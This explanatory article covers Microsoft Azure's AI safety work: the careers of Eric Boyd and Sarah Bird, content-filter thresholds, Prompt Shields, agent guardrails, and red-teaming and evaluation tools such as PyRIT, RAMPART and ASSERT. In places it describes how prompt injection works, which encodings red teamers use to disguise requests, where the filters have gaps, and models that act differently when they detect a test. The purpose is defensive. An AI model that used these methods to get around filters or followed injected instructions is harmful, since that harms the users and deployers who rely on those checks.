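# Eric Boyd, Sarah Bird and AI safety engineering on Microsoft Azure

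## Who has run Azure's AI platform and its safety engineering?

Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, rents computing power and software to other organisations, and artificial intelligence has become a growing part of what it rents over the past few years. Eric Boyd ran the group that built and operated Microsoft's AI platform from 2015 until spring 2026, when he left for the AI company Anthropic. He was responsible for the platform as a whole, including its speed, cost and customers. As of December 2026, Sarah Bird still leads the team that builds Microsoft's safety filters, tests and controls for AI. Her work concerns the harm that AI systems built on the platform might do.

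### What the platform sells

The main product is Microsoft Foundry, a service in which developers choose an AI model and build applications with it. Microsoft earlier called it Azure AI Studio and then Azure AI Foundry. Many of the models come from other companies, and OpenAI's GPT models are the best known. Microsoft (2025) added several more at its developer conference in May 2025, including Grok 3 from Elon Musk's company xAI, an image model from the German firm Black Forest Labs, and models from Hugging Face, a library of openly available models. Microsoft added Anthropic's Claude models later that year, and its announcement described Foundry as "a single place to use any model", with the controls a business needs to run AI applications and agents.

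An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by calling tools such as search, email or a database. A person decides whether to act on a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent may act on its own bad answer, for example by sending an email, before anyone checks it.

A customer could buy GPT or Claude directly from the company that made it, so Azure has to offer something besides the model. When Claude became generally available in Foundry, Microsoft argued that the obstacle for many companies is whether they can "procure it, govern it, secure it, and operate it at scale". Microsoft was promoting its own product, but model developers and Azure customers do need different kinds of control. OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to refuse certain requests, and that training applies wherever the model is used. Neither company knows much about the application a particular hospital or bank will build,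 which documents the model will read, or which tools it will be able to call. A children's tutoring service may want to block any description of violence, while a police force summarising witness statements needs to include it. Developers also train their models to refuse different requests, so a customer who switches from one company's model to another's gets different refusals unless some layer outside the model stays the same.

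Microsoft builds that outer layer. The best-known part is the content filter, a set of classifiers that check a model's inputs and outputs and can block either. Microsoft has a direct interest in the layer working, because it builds its own Copilot assistants on the same platform it sells to customers.

Microsoft calls all of this "responsible AI". The term covers a set of principles, internal rules and a good deal of engineering. Different people are in charge of each, so it is easy to credit or blame the wrong person.

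### Eric Boyd and the AI platform

Boyd came to AI from advertising. He earned a computer science degree at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and then spent about a decade at Yahoo, becoming vice president of platform engineering. He left Yahoo in 2008, according to CRN's *Anthropic Taps Microsoft Azure AI Veteran For Infrastructure Role*, which draws on his LinkedIn account. He then ran engineering at Mochi Media, an advertising startup that the Chinese company Shanda Games bought. According to MIT Technology Review's speaker biography, *Eric Boyd*, he joined Microsoft in 2009 to create a search advertising team in Silicon Valley, moved to Bellevue, Washington, in 2011 to lead development of Bing Ads, and took over the AI platform in 2015.

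Boyd's group at Bing built large-scale serving systems and the data analytics behind paid search ads. An AI platform needs similar software, which must answer an enormous number of requests quickly and cheaply. Azure's early AI platform consisted of Azure Machine Learning, a service for training models; Cognitive Services, a set of ready-made AI functions; a search product; and internal systems that allocated graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, among Microsoft's teams. In 2018 the chief executive, Satya Nadella, put Boyd in charge of the Azure AI team, CRN reported. Large language models, which produce text and code, arrived while he led the team, and his organisation sold them first through the Azure OpenAI Service and later through Foundry.

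Accounts of his rank conflict. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, wrote that he became president of the AI platform in 2015. The MIT Technology Review biography and Neowin's *Microsoft forms a new AI org with a former Meta executive*, a report on a January 2025 reorganisation, give his title as corporate vice president, a lower rank. By the time he left, the trade press was calling him president. Most likely he was still a corporate vice president in January 2025 and became president within the next fifteen months, and GeekWire probably used his last title when describing his 2015 appointment.

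Microsoft created CoreAI, the engineering division to which the platform now belongs, in the reorganisation of January 2025. Nadella (2025) announced in *Introducing CoreAI*, a memo to employees, that it would combine the developer division, which makes programming tools, with Boyd's AI platform and several teams from the office of the chief technology officer, including the one responsible for AI supercomputers. The division was to build a complete set of software for creating and running AI applications and agents, both for Microsoft's own products and for outside customers. Jay Parikh, a former Meta executive who had joined Microsoft in 2024, became its head, and Nadella named Boyd as one of four executives who would report to him. Scott Guthrie kept Cloud + AI, the division that runs Azure's underlying infrastructure. Nadella mentioned safety once in the memo, as something to improve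 along with performance when adapting models to particular industries, and he named neither Bird nor a responsible AI team.

Boyd stayed for a little over a year. GeekWire reported around the start of April 2026 that he was leaving Microsoft after nearly 17 years, but did not say where he was going. On 7 April he announced on LinkedIn that he had joined Anthropic to lead its infrastructure team. Thurrott's *Anthropic Hires Microsoft AI Executive*, citing Bloomberg, reported that he had overseen about 1,500 people at Microsoft.

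Boyd's new job at Anthropic is in infrastructure, with no stated role in safety. Rahul Patil, Anthropic's chief technology officer, wrote that Boyd would build and scale the systems the company needs for research and for meeting customer demand. Redmond Magazine's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft Azure AI Executive Eric Boyd as Infrastructure Chief* notes that at Microsoft he had overseen the engineering that hosted Anthropic's models on Azure.

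### Who took over from Boyd

Microsoft does not appear to have named a successor, though its own web pages are unreliable on this. In November 2026, seven months after Boyd left, his author page on the Azure blog, *Eric Boyd*, still listed him as leader of the AI platform team. It also placed the team in Cloud + AI, which the team had left almost two years earlier.

Tina Schuchman's name comes up most readily. She returned to Microsoft in February 2025 as a vice president of engineering for CoreAI's agent platform, according to CRN's *20 Big Microsoft Executive Hires So Far In 2025* (2025). On 28 October 2026 she signed a post on Microsoft's corporate blog as corporate vice president for Foundry. But Microsoft's *Tina Schuchman* gives her area as product and engineering for the Foundry agent platform, the part developers use to build, deploy and operate agents. Boyd's remit was wider and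 included model hosting, machine learning tools, speech and vision services, and the management of graphics processors.

Schuchman is also not the only person with that title. Yina Arenas signed a post on Microsoft's blog as corporate vice president for Microsoft Foundry on 16 March 2026, while Boyd was still at the company, and Microsoft's *Yina Arenas* gave her the same title that autumn. The rank therefore existed beneath Boyd, and holding it now doesn't show that someone inherited his job. Most likely, several vice presidents share his former work under Parikh, who was still signing as executive vice president of CoreAI in June 2026.

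Boyd's exit was one of several from the top of CoreAI, though Bird has stayed. Julia Liuson, who ran the developer division and was another of the four executives in Nadella's memo, announced her retirement after more than 34 years at Microsoft. GeekWire reported that she would work full-time until the end of June 2026 and then advise Parikh, and that Microsoft had not publicly named a replacement. Asha Sharma, president of CoreAI's product group, left to run Microsoft's gaming business, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Xbox Leadership Shake-Up Signals AI Shift*.

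### Sarah Bird and safety engineering

Bird also trained in building systems. She took her doctorate in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, under Turing Award winner Dave Patterson, Krste Asanović and Burton Smith, all known for designing computers. According to her official Microsoft biography, *Sarah Bird*, she was a founding researcher of FATE, a Microsoft research group on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI. She was also a founding member of the AI ethics group at Facebook, now Meta.

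Bird worked at Microsoft twice, with a job at Facebook in between. The biography gives no dates and puts the Facebook job "before joining Microsoft", which wrongly suggests that FATE came afterwards. The software projects she led roughly date these moves. Facebook and Microsoft launched ONNX, a common file format for AI models, in 2017. PyTorch 1.0, a version of Facebook's software for building neural networks, came out in 2018. Fairlearn, a toolkit for measuring whether a model treats groups of people differently, is a Microsoft project, and Bird was the first author of the company's 2020 paper on it. So she was at Facebook around 2018 and back at Microsoft by 2020.

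In her second period there, she moved from research to products. She worked on the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and on the assistant that Microsoft launched in February 2023 as part of the new Bing and later renamed Copilot. She also contributed to the Microsoft Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rulebook. She is now Chief Product Officer of Responsible AI. The team she leads looks for emerging risks, develops ways to test for them, and builds what Microsoft calls "mitigations and controls" for the company's products and for customers. In June 2026 the team released two open-source projects: ASSERT, which automates safety tests, and Agent Control Specification, a format for attaching safety checks to agents. Bird is also site lead for Microsoft's engineering and research division in New York.

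Bird and Boyd both worked on safety products. On Boyd's author page, Microsoft lists "Responsible AI/Content Safety" among the things his team developed, alongside speech recognition, search and machine learning tools. As head of the platform, Boyd was the executive responsible for a safety product that Azure customers used, while Bird was the specialist whose team worked on such controls across the company. Neither biography mentions a reporting line between them. It would be a mistake to treat Boyd as a safety researcher or to assume that Bird decided which models Azure sold.

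### The other people in charge of responsible AI

Several other Microsoft executives have titles or duties close to Bird's. Natasha Crampton is the company's chief responsible AI officer, a post she held in July 2026 when Euronews interviewed her for *‘AI sovereignty doesn’t mean doing it alone,’ says Microsoft's AI responsibility chief* (2026). Her role is in policy, and her office writes the rules that Microsoft's product teams must follow. She also speaks for the company on public questions such as the reach of AI in poorer countries. Bird's engineers build the software that product teams use to meet those rules.

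Jenny Lay-Flurrie, previously the chief accessibility officer, has headed the Trusted Technology Group since February 2026. According to GeekWire, the group covers accessibility, digital safety, privacy, enterprise resilience, responsible business practices and responsible AI, which is Crampton's field.

The AI Red Team is a unit of specialists who attack Microsoft's AI systems to find their faults. Bird's official biography does not list the Red Team among her responsibilities, but outsiders easily confuse it with her team, which also devises tests.

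Mustafa Suleyman's Microsoft AI is less closely connected to Azure's AI platform and its safety engineering. Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, joined Microsoft in March 2024 to lead a new consumer AI unit, whose products included Copilot. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that he launched a team in November 2025 to build very advanced models of Microsoft's own. After Microsoft split up its Copilot organisation in March 2026, he hired Ali Farhadi, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, to work under him, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft’s latest AI hire frees Mustafa Suleyman to chase superintelligence*. By August 2026 Farhadi was leading the advanced-models team, and he described its long-term mission as self-sufficiency in an interview with Foley (2026) in *Microsoft 2.5*.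 Suleyman was still chief executive of Microsoft AI in late November 2026, when Abhijith M B (2026) reported in *Really, really nervous* on his warnings about AI that improves AI.

Microsoft AI trains models, so it can influence how they behave before any filter is applied. In September 2026 it opened a public consultation, *Humanist AI in practice* (2026), on a code of conduct for its MAI models. OpenAI trains GPT and Anthropic trains Claude, so Microsoft controls only the layer around those models. For MAI models, Microsoft is responsible for both the training and the surrounding layer, through two organisations with different heads.

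The table gives the main posts, with the dates that public records support.

| Person | Post | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Boyd | Search advertising at Microsoft, then head of Bing Ads development | 2009–2015 |
| Eric Boyd | Head of the AI platform (Azure AI from 2018; part of CoreAI from January 2025) | 2015–spring 2026 |
| Eric Boyd | Head of infrastructure, Anthropic | From April 2026 |
| Sarah Bird | Founding researcher, Microsoft FATE group | Before her time at Facebook |
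| Sarah Bird | Founding member of Facebook's AI ethics group | Around 2018 |
| Sarah Bird | Responsible AI at Microsoft, now as Chief Product Officer | Back by 2020; in post in 2026 |
| Jay Parikh | Executive vice president, CoreAI | From January 2025 |
| Yina Arenas | Corporate vice president, Microsoft Foundry | By March 2026 |
| Tina Schuchman | Corporate vice president, Foundry (agent platform) | By October 2026 |
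| Natasha Crampton | Chief responsible AI officer | In post in July 2026 |
| Jenny Lay-Flurrie | Head of the Trusted Technology Group | From February 2026 |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Chief executive, Microsoft AI | From March 2024 |

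## How does Azure's content filter decide what to block?

Azure's filter scores text and images for harm and blocks those that reach a limit the customer can adjust. Its classifiers, which Microsoft calls Azure AI Content Safety, are separate from the model that writes the answers. A harmful answer can get through because a classifier misjudged it or because the customer set the limit too high.

### One request from start to finish

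Suppose a bank builds a customer-service assistant on a GPT model in Foundry. The bank's application sends each customer's question to Azure, where the classifiers score it. If a score reaches the bank's limit, Azure returns an error instead of an answer. Otherwise the model writes an answer, and the classifiers score that too. The application then receives either the text or a response marked "content_filter", usually with no text in it. The bank's developers decide what the customer sees in that case, perhaps a request to rephrase.

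Some applications display an answer while the model is still writing it. For these, Azure releases the text in segments and stops if the classifiers detect something over the limit, but the user may already have read the beginning.

The filter can also fail to run. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filtering system is down or too slow, the request goes through without it. The application still gets the normal success code, and the only sign of the failure is an error message in the part of the response that lists the filter's results. Microsoft advises developers to check for that message. An application that ignores it will show people unfiltered answers without its operators knowing. Microsoft has chosen to keep customers' applications running during a fault, which is reasonable for a shop's product search but harder to defend for a children's tutor.

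### Severity levels and thresholds

The classifiers cover four categories of harm: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. They rate the severity of each text or image as safe, low, medium or high. Microsoft defines the levels separately for each category. For violence, "You are the bomb" is safe when someone means it as a compliment, and a violent scene in a novel is low. Instructions for attacking a person are medium. The high level includes terrorist propaganda and plans for bombings.

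The filter acts on content at or above the severity threshold. For OpenAI's text models on Azure, the default threshold is medium in all four categories, for both prompts and answers. Customers can set a different threshold for each category, and different ones for prompts and answers.

| Threshold | Low-severity content | Medium-severity content | High-severity content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
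| Medium (default) | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| High | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |

A low threshold therefore blocks the most, but Microsoft's documentation is confusing on this. *Configure content filters* correctly describes blocking at low, medium and high severity as the "strictest" configuration. But Microsoft's overview of guardrails, as it stood in June 2026, labelled the low threshold "Least restrictive" and the high one "Most restrictive". These labels contradicted the descriptions in the same table, which stated that low flags everything from low severity upwards and that high flags only the most severe content. Microsoft repeated the labels on its page of severity definitions. In its configuration guide, Microsoft also tells developers to start restrictive by choosing "higher severity thresholds", which, if followed literally, would give them the weakest setting.

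The problem likely arises because two scales run in opposite directions. An unofficial guide, *Microsoft Foundry Content Safety & Guardrails*, recommends a portal setting called "Lowest blocking" to customers who want fewer blocks, and Microsoft's overview uses "High blocking" for a setting that is too strict. On that scale "high" means that the filter blocks a lot, but on the severity scale it means that the filter blocks only the worst content. Developers can avoid the problem by checking which severity levels a setting blocks.

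The strictest threshold, low, can be less safe than a looser one. Microsoft rates personal accounts of self-harm as low severity, including requests for professional help, so a counselling service that chose this threshold would block messages from some of the people it exists to help. The high threshold would let through instructions for attacking someone, which are rated only medium, though the model might still refuse to write them.

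The definitions also overlap. Microsoft counts violent terms in historical and educational contexts as safe, yet it lists historical references to genocide and the Holocaust under medium violence, even when the writer doesn't endorse them. A history lesson could plausibly fall at either level, and the default setting would allow it if rated safe but block it if rated medium.

### How often is the filter wrong?

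Even an accurate filter can produce mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. In an invented example, 1,000 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and the filter correctly blocks 95% of them, or 950. It also wrongly blocks 1% of the 999,000 harmless requests, or 9,990. The filter judges about 99% of all requests correctly, but only about 9% of its blocks are correct. If it wrongly blocked only 0.1% of harmless requests, there would be 999 false blocks, or about one for each correct block.

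Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text. To choose well, a customer would need to know the error rates, and Microsoft gives none with its severity definitions or its list of default settings. It tells customers to run their own tests, which is sensible because their needs differ so much, but this leaves small customers to measure error rates that Microsoft is much better placed to measure.

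Microsoft trained and tested the text classifiers for the four harm categories in English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. Arabic, Hindi and Russian are not on that list. The service accepts many other languages, but Microsoft warns that quality may vary. Customers can also train a filter for their own category by supplying examples, but Microsoft says these custom categories currently work well only in English.

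### Attacks, copied text and unsupported answers

Microsoft uses separate classifiers for attacks, copied material and some other risks because the severity scale does not suit every problem. A prompt that tries to make a model ignore its instructions, for example, may contain nothing hateful or violent. Most of these classifiers give a yes-or-no result. The table shows the defaults that Microsoft lists for OpenAI's text models.

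| Check | What it examines | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Four harm categories | Prompts and answers | On, at medium |
| Prompt Shields for direct attacks | The user's prompt | On |
| Prompt Shields for indirect attacks | Documents included in the prompt | Off |
| Spotlighting (preview) | Documents included in the prompt | Off |
| Protected material, text and code | Answers | On |
| Groundedness (preview) | Answers | Off |
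| Personal information (preview) | Answers | Off |

Image generators have extra checks, including ones for depictions of public figures and deceptive images of political candidates.

Prompt Shields are the classifiers that detect prompt injection, which is text written to make a model disregard its instructions. Zarfati (2024) announced them on Microsoft's community blog in March 2024. Microsoft renamed its existing detector for direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker, and added one for indirect attacks, in which the hostile text is in a document, email or web page that the model reads. For example, a user who asks an assistant to summarise a supplier's email may not know that the email contains instructions for the assistant.

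Indirect attacks work because a language model receives everything as one stream of text and cannot reliably distinguish the customer's instructions from words in a document. Spotlighting is meant to mark the difference. Microsoft converts the document into base-64, a standard encoding that turns text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, and the system instructs the model to treat text in that form as less trustworthy than ordinary prompts. The model can still read the document, but a command hidden inside no longer looks like a command from the user. The encoded text is longer, so the customer may pay more for each request. The feature was off by default, according to a Microsoft description from July 2025.

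Even when the check for indirect attacks is switched on, it protects only the documents in a prompt that developers have marked with tags Microsoft specifies. Outside researchers reported in 2025 that attackers who adapt to commercial prompt-injection detectors, including Prompt Shields, can often evade them. Prompt Shields are still worth having because they stop some attacks with little effort, but an application shouldn't rely on them alone to protect anything valuable.

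Protected-material detection checks for copying. One classifier compares answers with known text such as song lyrics, recipes and articles. Another compares code with public GitHub repositories and can give the developer the source and licence of a match. Customers may turn both off, but they might lose coverage under Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment, a promise to defend them against certain copyright claims.

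Groundedness detection checks whether the source material supports an answer. For example, if a hospital asks a model to summarize its leaflet on a medicine and the summary mentions a side effect that isn't in the leaflet, the classifier should flag it. Microsoft restricts the version in the content filter to answers that appear as the model writes them, and *Content filtering overview* lists only four Azure regions where that version is available.

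Microsoft also advertises a correction feature, which it describes as a custom language model that compares an answer's claims with the source data and corrects the unsupported ones. Microsoft promises outputs that are "reliable, accurate, and grounded in data", but the promise of accuracy goes too far. If the hospital's leaflet gives an outdated dose, a summary that repeats the dose is grounded but wrong. The feature would also treat a true statement as an error if the leaflet omitted it. The corrector is itself a language model, so it can make mistakes too. Correction is most useful where the customer has good source documents and wants answers that stay close to them.

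### Guardrails for agents

A filter that checks only the first prompt and the final answer would miss everything an agent does with its tools in between. Microsoft's controls used to cover only the model itself. In September 2025, Parashar (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, told a customer that content filters could not be attached to agents. By June 2026, Microsoft offered agent guardrails as a preview, a feature still under development.

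A guardrail is a named set of controls. Each control states a risk, where to check for it and what to do when a classifier finds it. Microsoft provides four checkpoints:

- **User input:** the filter checks the request before the model receives it. A block ends the interaction there.
- **Tool call:** the filter checks what the agent is about to send to a tool. If it finds a problem, the tool doesn't run and the agent stops until the user writes again.
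- **Tool response:** the filter checks what the tool sends back. A block keeps hostile text out of the agent's memory and stops the agent immediately.
- **Output:** the filter checks the final answer.

The tool-response checkpoint matters most for indirect prompt injection, because outside emails and web pages enter there. The tool-call checkpoint comes just before the agent acts. Microsoft also has a control called task adherence, which checks for actions that don't fit the user's request. It might flag an agent that tries to delete a meeting when the user asked only for a summary of the day.

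An agent's guardrail completely replaces the guardrail of the model underneath it. In Microsoft's example, a model has violence detection set to high for input and output. An agent using that model has it set to low for both, and has no violence control for tool calls or tool responses. Azure applies only the agent's settings, so it checks the user's request and the final answer at the low threshold, which is stricter than the model's, and doesn't check tool calls or responses for violence at all. Someone who believed the "least restrictive" label would think the agent was more lenient than the model on input and output.

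An agent inherits its model's guardrail if the developer doesn't assign it one. This default does not cover hosted agents, which are customers' own software packaged to run on Azure. Microsoft's *Add a content safety guardrail to a hosted agent* warns that a hosted agent runs without a content safety guardrail if the developer leaves out the relevant setting.

The tool checks work only with tools that support them. Microsoft lists eight, including Azure AI Search, SharePoint and Browser Automation. For any other tool, a developer can add the control and see it in the guardrail, but it has no effect. The guardrails apply only to agents built in Foundry's agent service, not to outside agents that a customer has registered there.

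Microsoft has tried to make the choices easier with a guided set-up, in which the developer answers questions about who will use the agent, where its inputs come from, whether it handles sensitive data and what its tools can do. An agent for the public gets stricter filtering than one for employees. If the agent can send emails or change records, the set-up adds task adherence. Microsoft also says the set-up adds spotlighting for agents that call external tools, although the June 2026 overview listed spotlighting as unavailable for agents. Microsoft may have added support since then, so a developer should test for it before relying on it.

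Each checkpoint adds roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds. That delay hardly matters for a chatbot, which has only two checkpoints. An agent that makes ten tool calls, with a check before and after each, passes through 22 and could wait one to two seconds. Microsoft suggests that busy applications start with only the essential controls, so developers face some pressure to leave checks out.

### Who can turn the filter off?

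Any customer can change the severity thresholds and turn off Prompt Shields and protected-material detection. Customers need Microsoft's approval only to partly or fully turn off the four harm filters, or to set them to annotate mode, in which the classifiers still score the text but don't block it. Without approval, a developer can edit the harm controls on user input and output but cannot delete them.

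Customers apply through a form called Limited Access Review, and government customers have a separate form. According to *Configure content filters*, only "managed customers" may apply for full control, and Microsoft was not accepting new customers into that group. Most organisations therefore could not get the exemption.

The approval rule offers limited protection because a customer can choose the high threshold in every category without approval. The filter will then let through the instructions for violence that Microsoft rates as medium. The rule also depends on how the customer runs the model. Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* covers serverless deployments, in which Azure manages the machines, in the older version of the Foundry portal. A customer can switch off content filtering for one of these deployments, and Microsoft mentions no application.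 Image models on these deployments start at the low threshold, so the default is stricter than for OpenAI's image generators but easier to remove.

An organisation's administrators can also require a minimum set of guardrail controls for model deployments across a whole Azure subscription. A bank's central security team could use this to stop one department from loosening its filters.

### Foundry Safety

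In November 2026 Microsoft grouped these controls under the name Foundry Safety. Microsoft's announcement, *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?*, lists five parts. Guardrails are the settings developers choose. The policy engine underneath, called "agent controls", combines fixed rules, classifiers and judgments by language models. Microsoft says agent controls can also govern agents running outside Foundry, which would fill one of the gaps in the June version. Safety Rubric Evaluators and the AI Red Teaming Agent test whether the protections work. The fifth part is a compliance dashboard, which Microsoft presents as the new element.

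The dashboard is for organisations with hundreds of agents, where no single person knows how every agent is set up. Administrators can find every agent or model that breaks a given rule, and developers can see which rule an agent fails and what to change. The rules can restrict which models and tools people use and which outside addresses a hosted agent may contact. They can also require safety controls such as harmful-content filtering and protection against indirect attacks.

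A rule that requires agents to have certain guardrails is useful because most problems with guardrails come from settings that someone forgot or misunderstood. It should let a company find an agent that lacks a required guardrail before it causes trouble. But an agent can satisfy every rule and still have a classifier that misses harmful text or blocks harmless customers. Finding those errors requires tests with realistic prompts and documents.

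## How does Microsoft test models and agents for safety?

Microsoft tests AI systems through red teaming and evaluation. Red teamers try to make a system fail to find kinds of failure that nobody knew about, while evaluators measure how often a known failure occurs. Suppose a company builds a research agent that reads documents and web pages and can send email, and tells it not to email anyone outside the company. A red teamer might discover that the agent follows an instruction hidden in a web page and sends its notes to someone outside the company. An evaluator would then show the agent hundreds of similar pages and count how often it sends such an email.

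### Who does the testing

The AI Red Team carries out the attacks. Bird's engineers build tools for measuring failures, and the product teams run many of the measurements themselves. The Red Team and Bird's team appear to be separate groups that work closely together. Foundry's automated red-teaming service runs on the Red Team's software. Microsoft publishes ASSERT, which turns written requirements into tests, under its Responsible AI team's name, but thanks Ram Shankar Siva Kumar of the AI Red Team in the credits.

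Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes how this worked for Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and schedules meetings. The AI Red Team and a policy group identified the main risks, including prompt injection. The product team then built its own evaluations to measure these risks and required Cowork to get the user's approval before sending or changing anything, unless the original request gave permission. Microsoft says the evaluations showed "a higher degree of resistance" but doesn't give a rate.

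Microsoft gives more detail about how it tested MAI-Image-1, an image generator. Testers first attacked the model with no filters, then added filters and attacked it again. In a final check on child safety, they found that a prompt such as "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce pictures of children even though it didn't mention them. The team made the filter more sensitive and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures.

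Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, about 30% of which involved agents. Its Sensitive Uses programme, which examines systems that could affect people's legal status, safety or human rights, handled more than 450 cases in the same period. The AI Red Team ran more than 100 operations in 2025, about 50% more than in 2024. Microsoft also hired ten outside firms for general risk testing and worked with eight firms and government institutes on risks from biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

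A review can take much less work than a Red Team attack. Employees answer a few factual questions about their product, and software assigns the requirements the product has to meet. There was roughly one Red Team operation for every 25 reviews, so the Red Team probably doesn't attack most releases before they reach customers. Outsiders also find problems after release. Microsoft's security response centre received more than 11,000 reports in 2025, more than 600 of which became full AI safety or security cases.

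### From manual attacks to automated ones

Bird co-wrote an early Microsoft paper on automated evaluation, *A Framework for Automated Measurement of Responsible AI Harms in Generative AI Applications* (Magooda et al., 2023). In its method, a language model plays a user in conversations with the system under test, and a language model then scores the conversations against written guidelines. Teams could repeat the measurement whenever a product changed, which would be slow and expensive if people had to write and label every conversation. Several contributors to the paper, including Magooda, later worked on ASSERT.

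The AI Red Team released PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, in February 2024. It sends attack prompts to a system, scores the replies and can use the scores to choose the next prompt. Microsoft reported that in one exercise on a Copilot product, the team generated several thousand malicious prompts and scored the results in hours instead of weeks.

Human testers still attack the systems alongside automated tools. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel et al., 2025) draws on more than 80 operations and reports that simple attacks often work as well as sophisticated ones. For example, a model that refused a harmful request in text complied when testers placed the instructions inside an image. Testers also found an ordinary security hole in a video-processing application, caused by an outdated software component unrelated to the AI model. People were still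 needed to judge, for example, whether a reply was medically dangerous or offensive in a particular culture. The paper distinguishes red teaming from safety benchmarking because a benchmark contains only the harms its designers thought of, and it concludes that the work of securing an AI system is never finished.

### The AI Red Teaming Agent

Foundry customers can run some of these attacks themselves with the AI Red Teaming Agent, which uses PyRIT. Microsoft (2025) announced an expanded version in November 2025, still in preview, with more than 20 attack strategies. Some simply disguise the request, for example by writing it backwards or in Base64, and others take several turns of conversation. Customers can start a test from a web page without writing code, or have their software run one automatically whenever their agent changes.

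The expanded version also tests what agents do with tools. The research company could list emailing outsiders as a prohibited action. The service would write prompts designed to make the agent send such an email, and could also hide instructions in documents that a simulated tool returns. An evaluator then checks the agent's replies and tool calls. Microsoft requires a person to confirm the list of prohibited actions before the test runs, because a generic list would miss rules specific to the company.

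The main result is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that the evaluators score as successful. A low rate can still mean a serious weakness, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting through at least once. The rate also depends on which attacks the customer chose, so it is most useful for comparing two versions of an agent on the same attacks.

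The evaluators can also miscount. The one for data leaks checks for text formatted like an account number or other sensitive data, whether real or invented by the model, so some attacks counted as successful leak no real data. Microsoft acknowledges that researchers at its Sociotechnical Alignment Center have found significant problems with the validity of common red-teaming metrics and of scoring by language models.

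### RAMPART and Clarity

The AI Red Teaming Agent helps customers find faults, but a fixed fault can return when a team changes its agent. Microsoft released RAMPART in May 2026 to catch faults that return. According to Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity*, PyRIT is best suited to security researchers attacking a finished system, while RAMPART is for engineers still building one. An engineer turns a red-team finding into a test that runs automatically with every change to the code. RAMPART's most developed tests cover indirect prompt injection, the attack the stranger used to get the research agent's notes.

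A language model may behave differently each time, so RAMPART can run the same test repeatedly and require the agent to act safely in a minimum share of runs, which is 80% in Microsoft's example. That threshold would be far too low for the email rule, because an agent with a 10% chance of emailing an outsider in each run would pass a ten-run test about 93% of the time.

Teams use Clarity, released with RAMPART, before they write any code. It prompts them to define the problem they are trying to solve, and several AI reviewers look for ways the project could fail from different angles, such as security and human error. The team's decisions go into plain text files beside the code, and Clarity prompts the team to revisit them when the assumptions behind them change. For the research agent, a useful early question would be whether it needs to send email at all. If it could only write drafts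 for an employee to send, the company would need far fewer tests.

### How ASSERT turns a rule into tests

If the agent does need to send email, the company has to test whether it obeys the rule. General scores for helpfulness or toxicity wouldn't show this, because an email to an outsider can be both helpful and polite. Bird's team built ASSERT to test requirements specific to one product. Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* describes the process.

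ASSERT first defines the concept. The phrase "anyone outside the company", for example, leaves open whether to count a contractor with a company address, an employee's personal account, or a mailing list with one outside member. A language model drafts a fuller definition that includes such borderline cases, drawing on any earlier work on the subject.

It then builds a taxonomy, a list of specific behaviours that are allowed or forbidden. The list might forbid copying in an outsider or replying to everyone on a thread that includes a supplier, but would allow emailing a colleague about the supplier. Developers and policy experts can correct the list before going further. Human review is probably most valuable at this point, since every later stage depends on the list.

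Next, ASSERT generates the tests. The developer names the conditions that should vary, such as who is asking, what tools are available and whether the request comes all at once or over several turns. ASSERT spreads the tests across those conditions and mixes ordinary requests with attacks. The ordinary requests catch an agent that follows the rule only by refusing to send any email.

Finally, ASSERT runs the tests and scores them. It records the agent's trace, the tool calls and other steps behind the final answer. For example, the agent might say it sent the summary "to the team" when the trace shows an outside address among the recipients. An LLM judge, a language model that scores another system's output, reads the trace and gives a verdict, its reasons, the part of the policy it relied on and the step that decided the verdict. According to the project's code repository, responsibleai's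 *ASSERT*, all of this is saved in files on the developer's own computer so people can check the judge's reasoning.

Microsoft compared ASSERT with a simpler in-house method of generating tests, using five behaviours and three models. ASSERT covered about 1.2 times as much of the intended behaviour and found about 1.5 times as many cases worth inspecting. It also separated stronger from weaker systems more than four times as well. The results are promising, but Microsoft ran the study itself and chose the comparison method.

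Tests written by a language model can still miss what real users do. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Microsoft describes research in which reasoning models did this, and were more likely to comply with harmful requests framed as hypothetical or free of consequences.

In November 2026 Microsoft added evaluators to Foundry that likewise turn a customer's specifications and safety policies into tests scored by a language model.

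### How reliable is the LLM judge?

The usual figure for the judges' accuracy, 80–90% agreement with human annotators, comes from Microsoft's own launch post for ASSERT. Microsoft had LLM judges score complete test sets for more than ten behaviours, and people then checked a sample of cases for each risk. People agreed with each other on about 90% of cases, which is the top of the judges' typical range.

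Microsoft does not say how many cases people checked, how it chose them or which behaviours scored lowest. It also does not separate missed violations from false alarms, and agreement can look high when violations are rare. If the research agent broke the email rule in 10% of tests, a judge that marked every test as a pass would agree with a perfect human reviewer 90% of the time while missing every violation.

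Microsoft warns that some judge models are stricter than others, and that they can be unreliable when a policy distinction is subtle or specialised. It also says nobody should treat an ASSERT result as certification of compliance. For the email rule, a company could avoid much of the problem by using ordinary code to check each recipient's address against an approved list. The judge is more useful for checks that are hard to code, such as whether a message reveals a confidential finding.

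### How ACS enforces a rule

ASSERT can show that the research agent emails outsiders, but it doesn't stop the agent from doing so. Microsoft offers Agent Control Specification (ACS) to block such actions. Like Foundry's guardrails, ACS runs checks at fixed points in an agent's work, but it is meant for agents built with any company's software.

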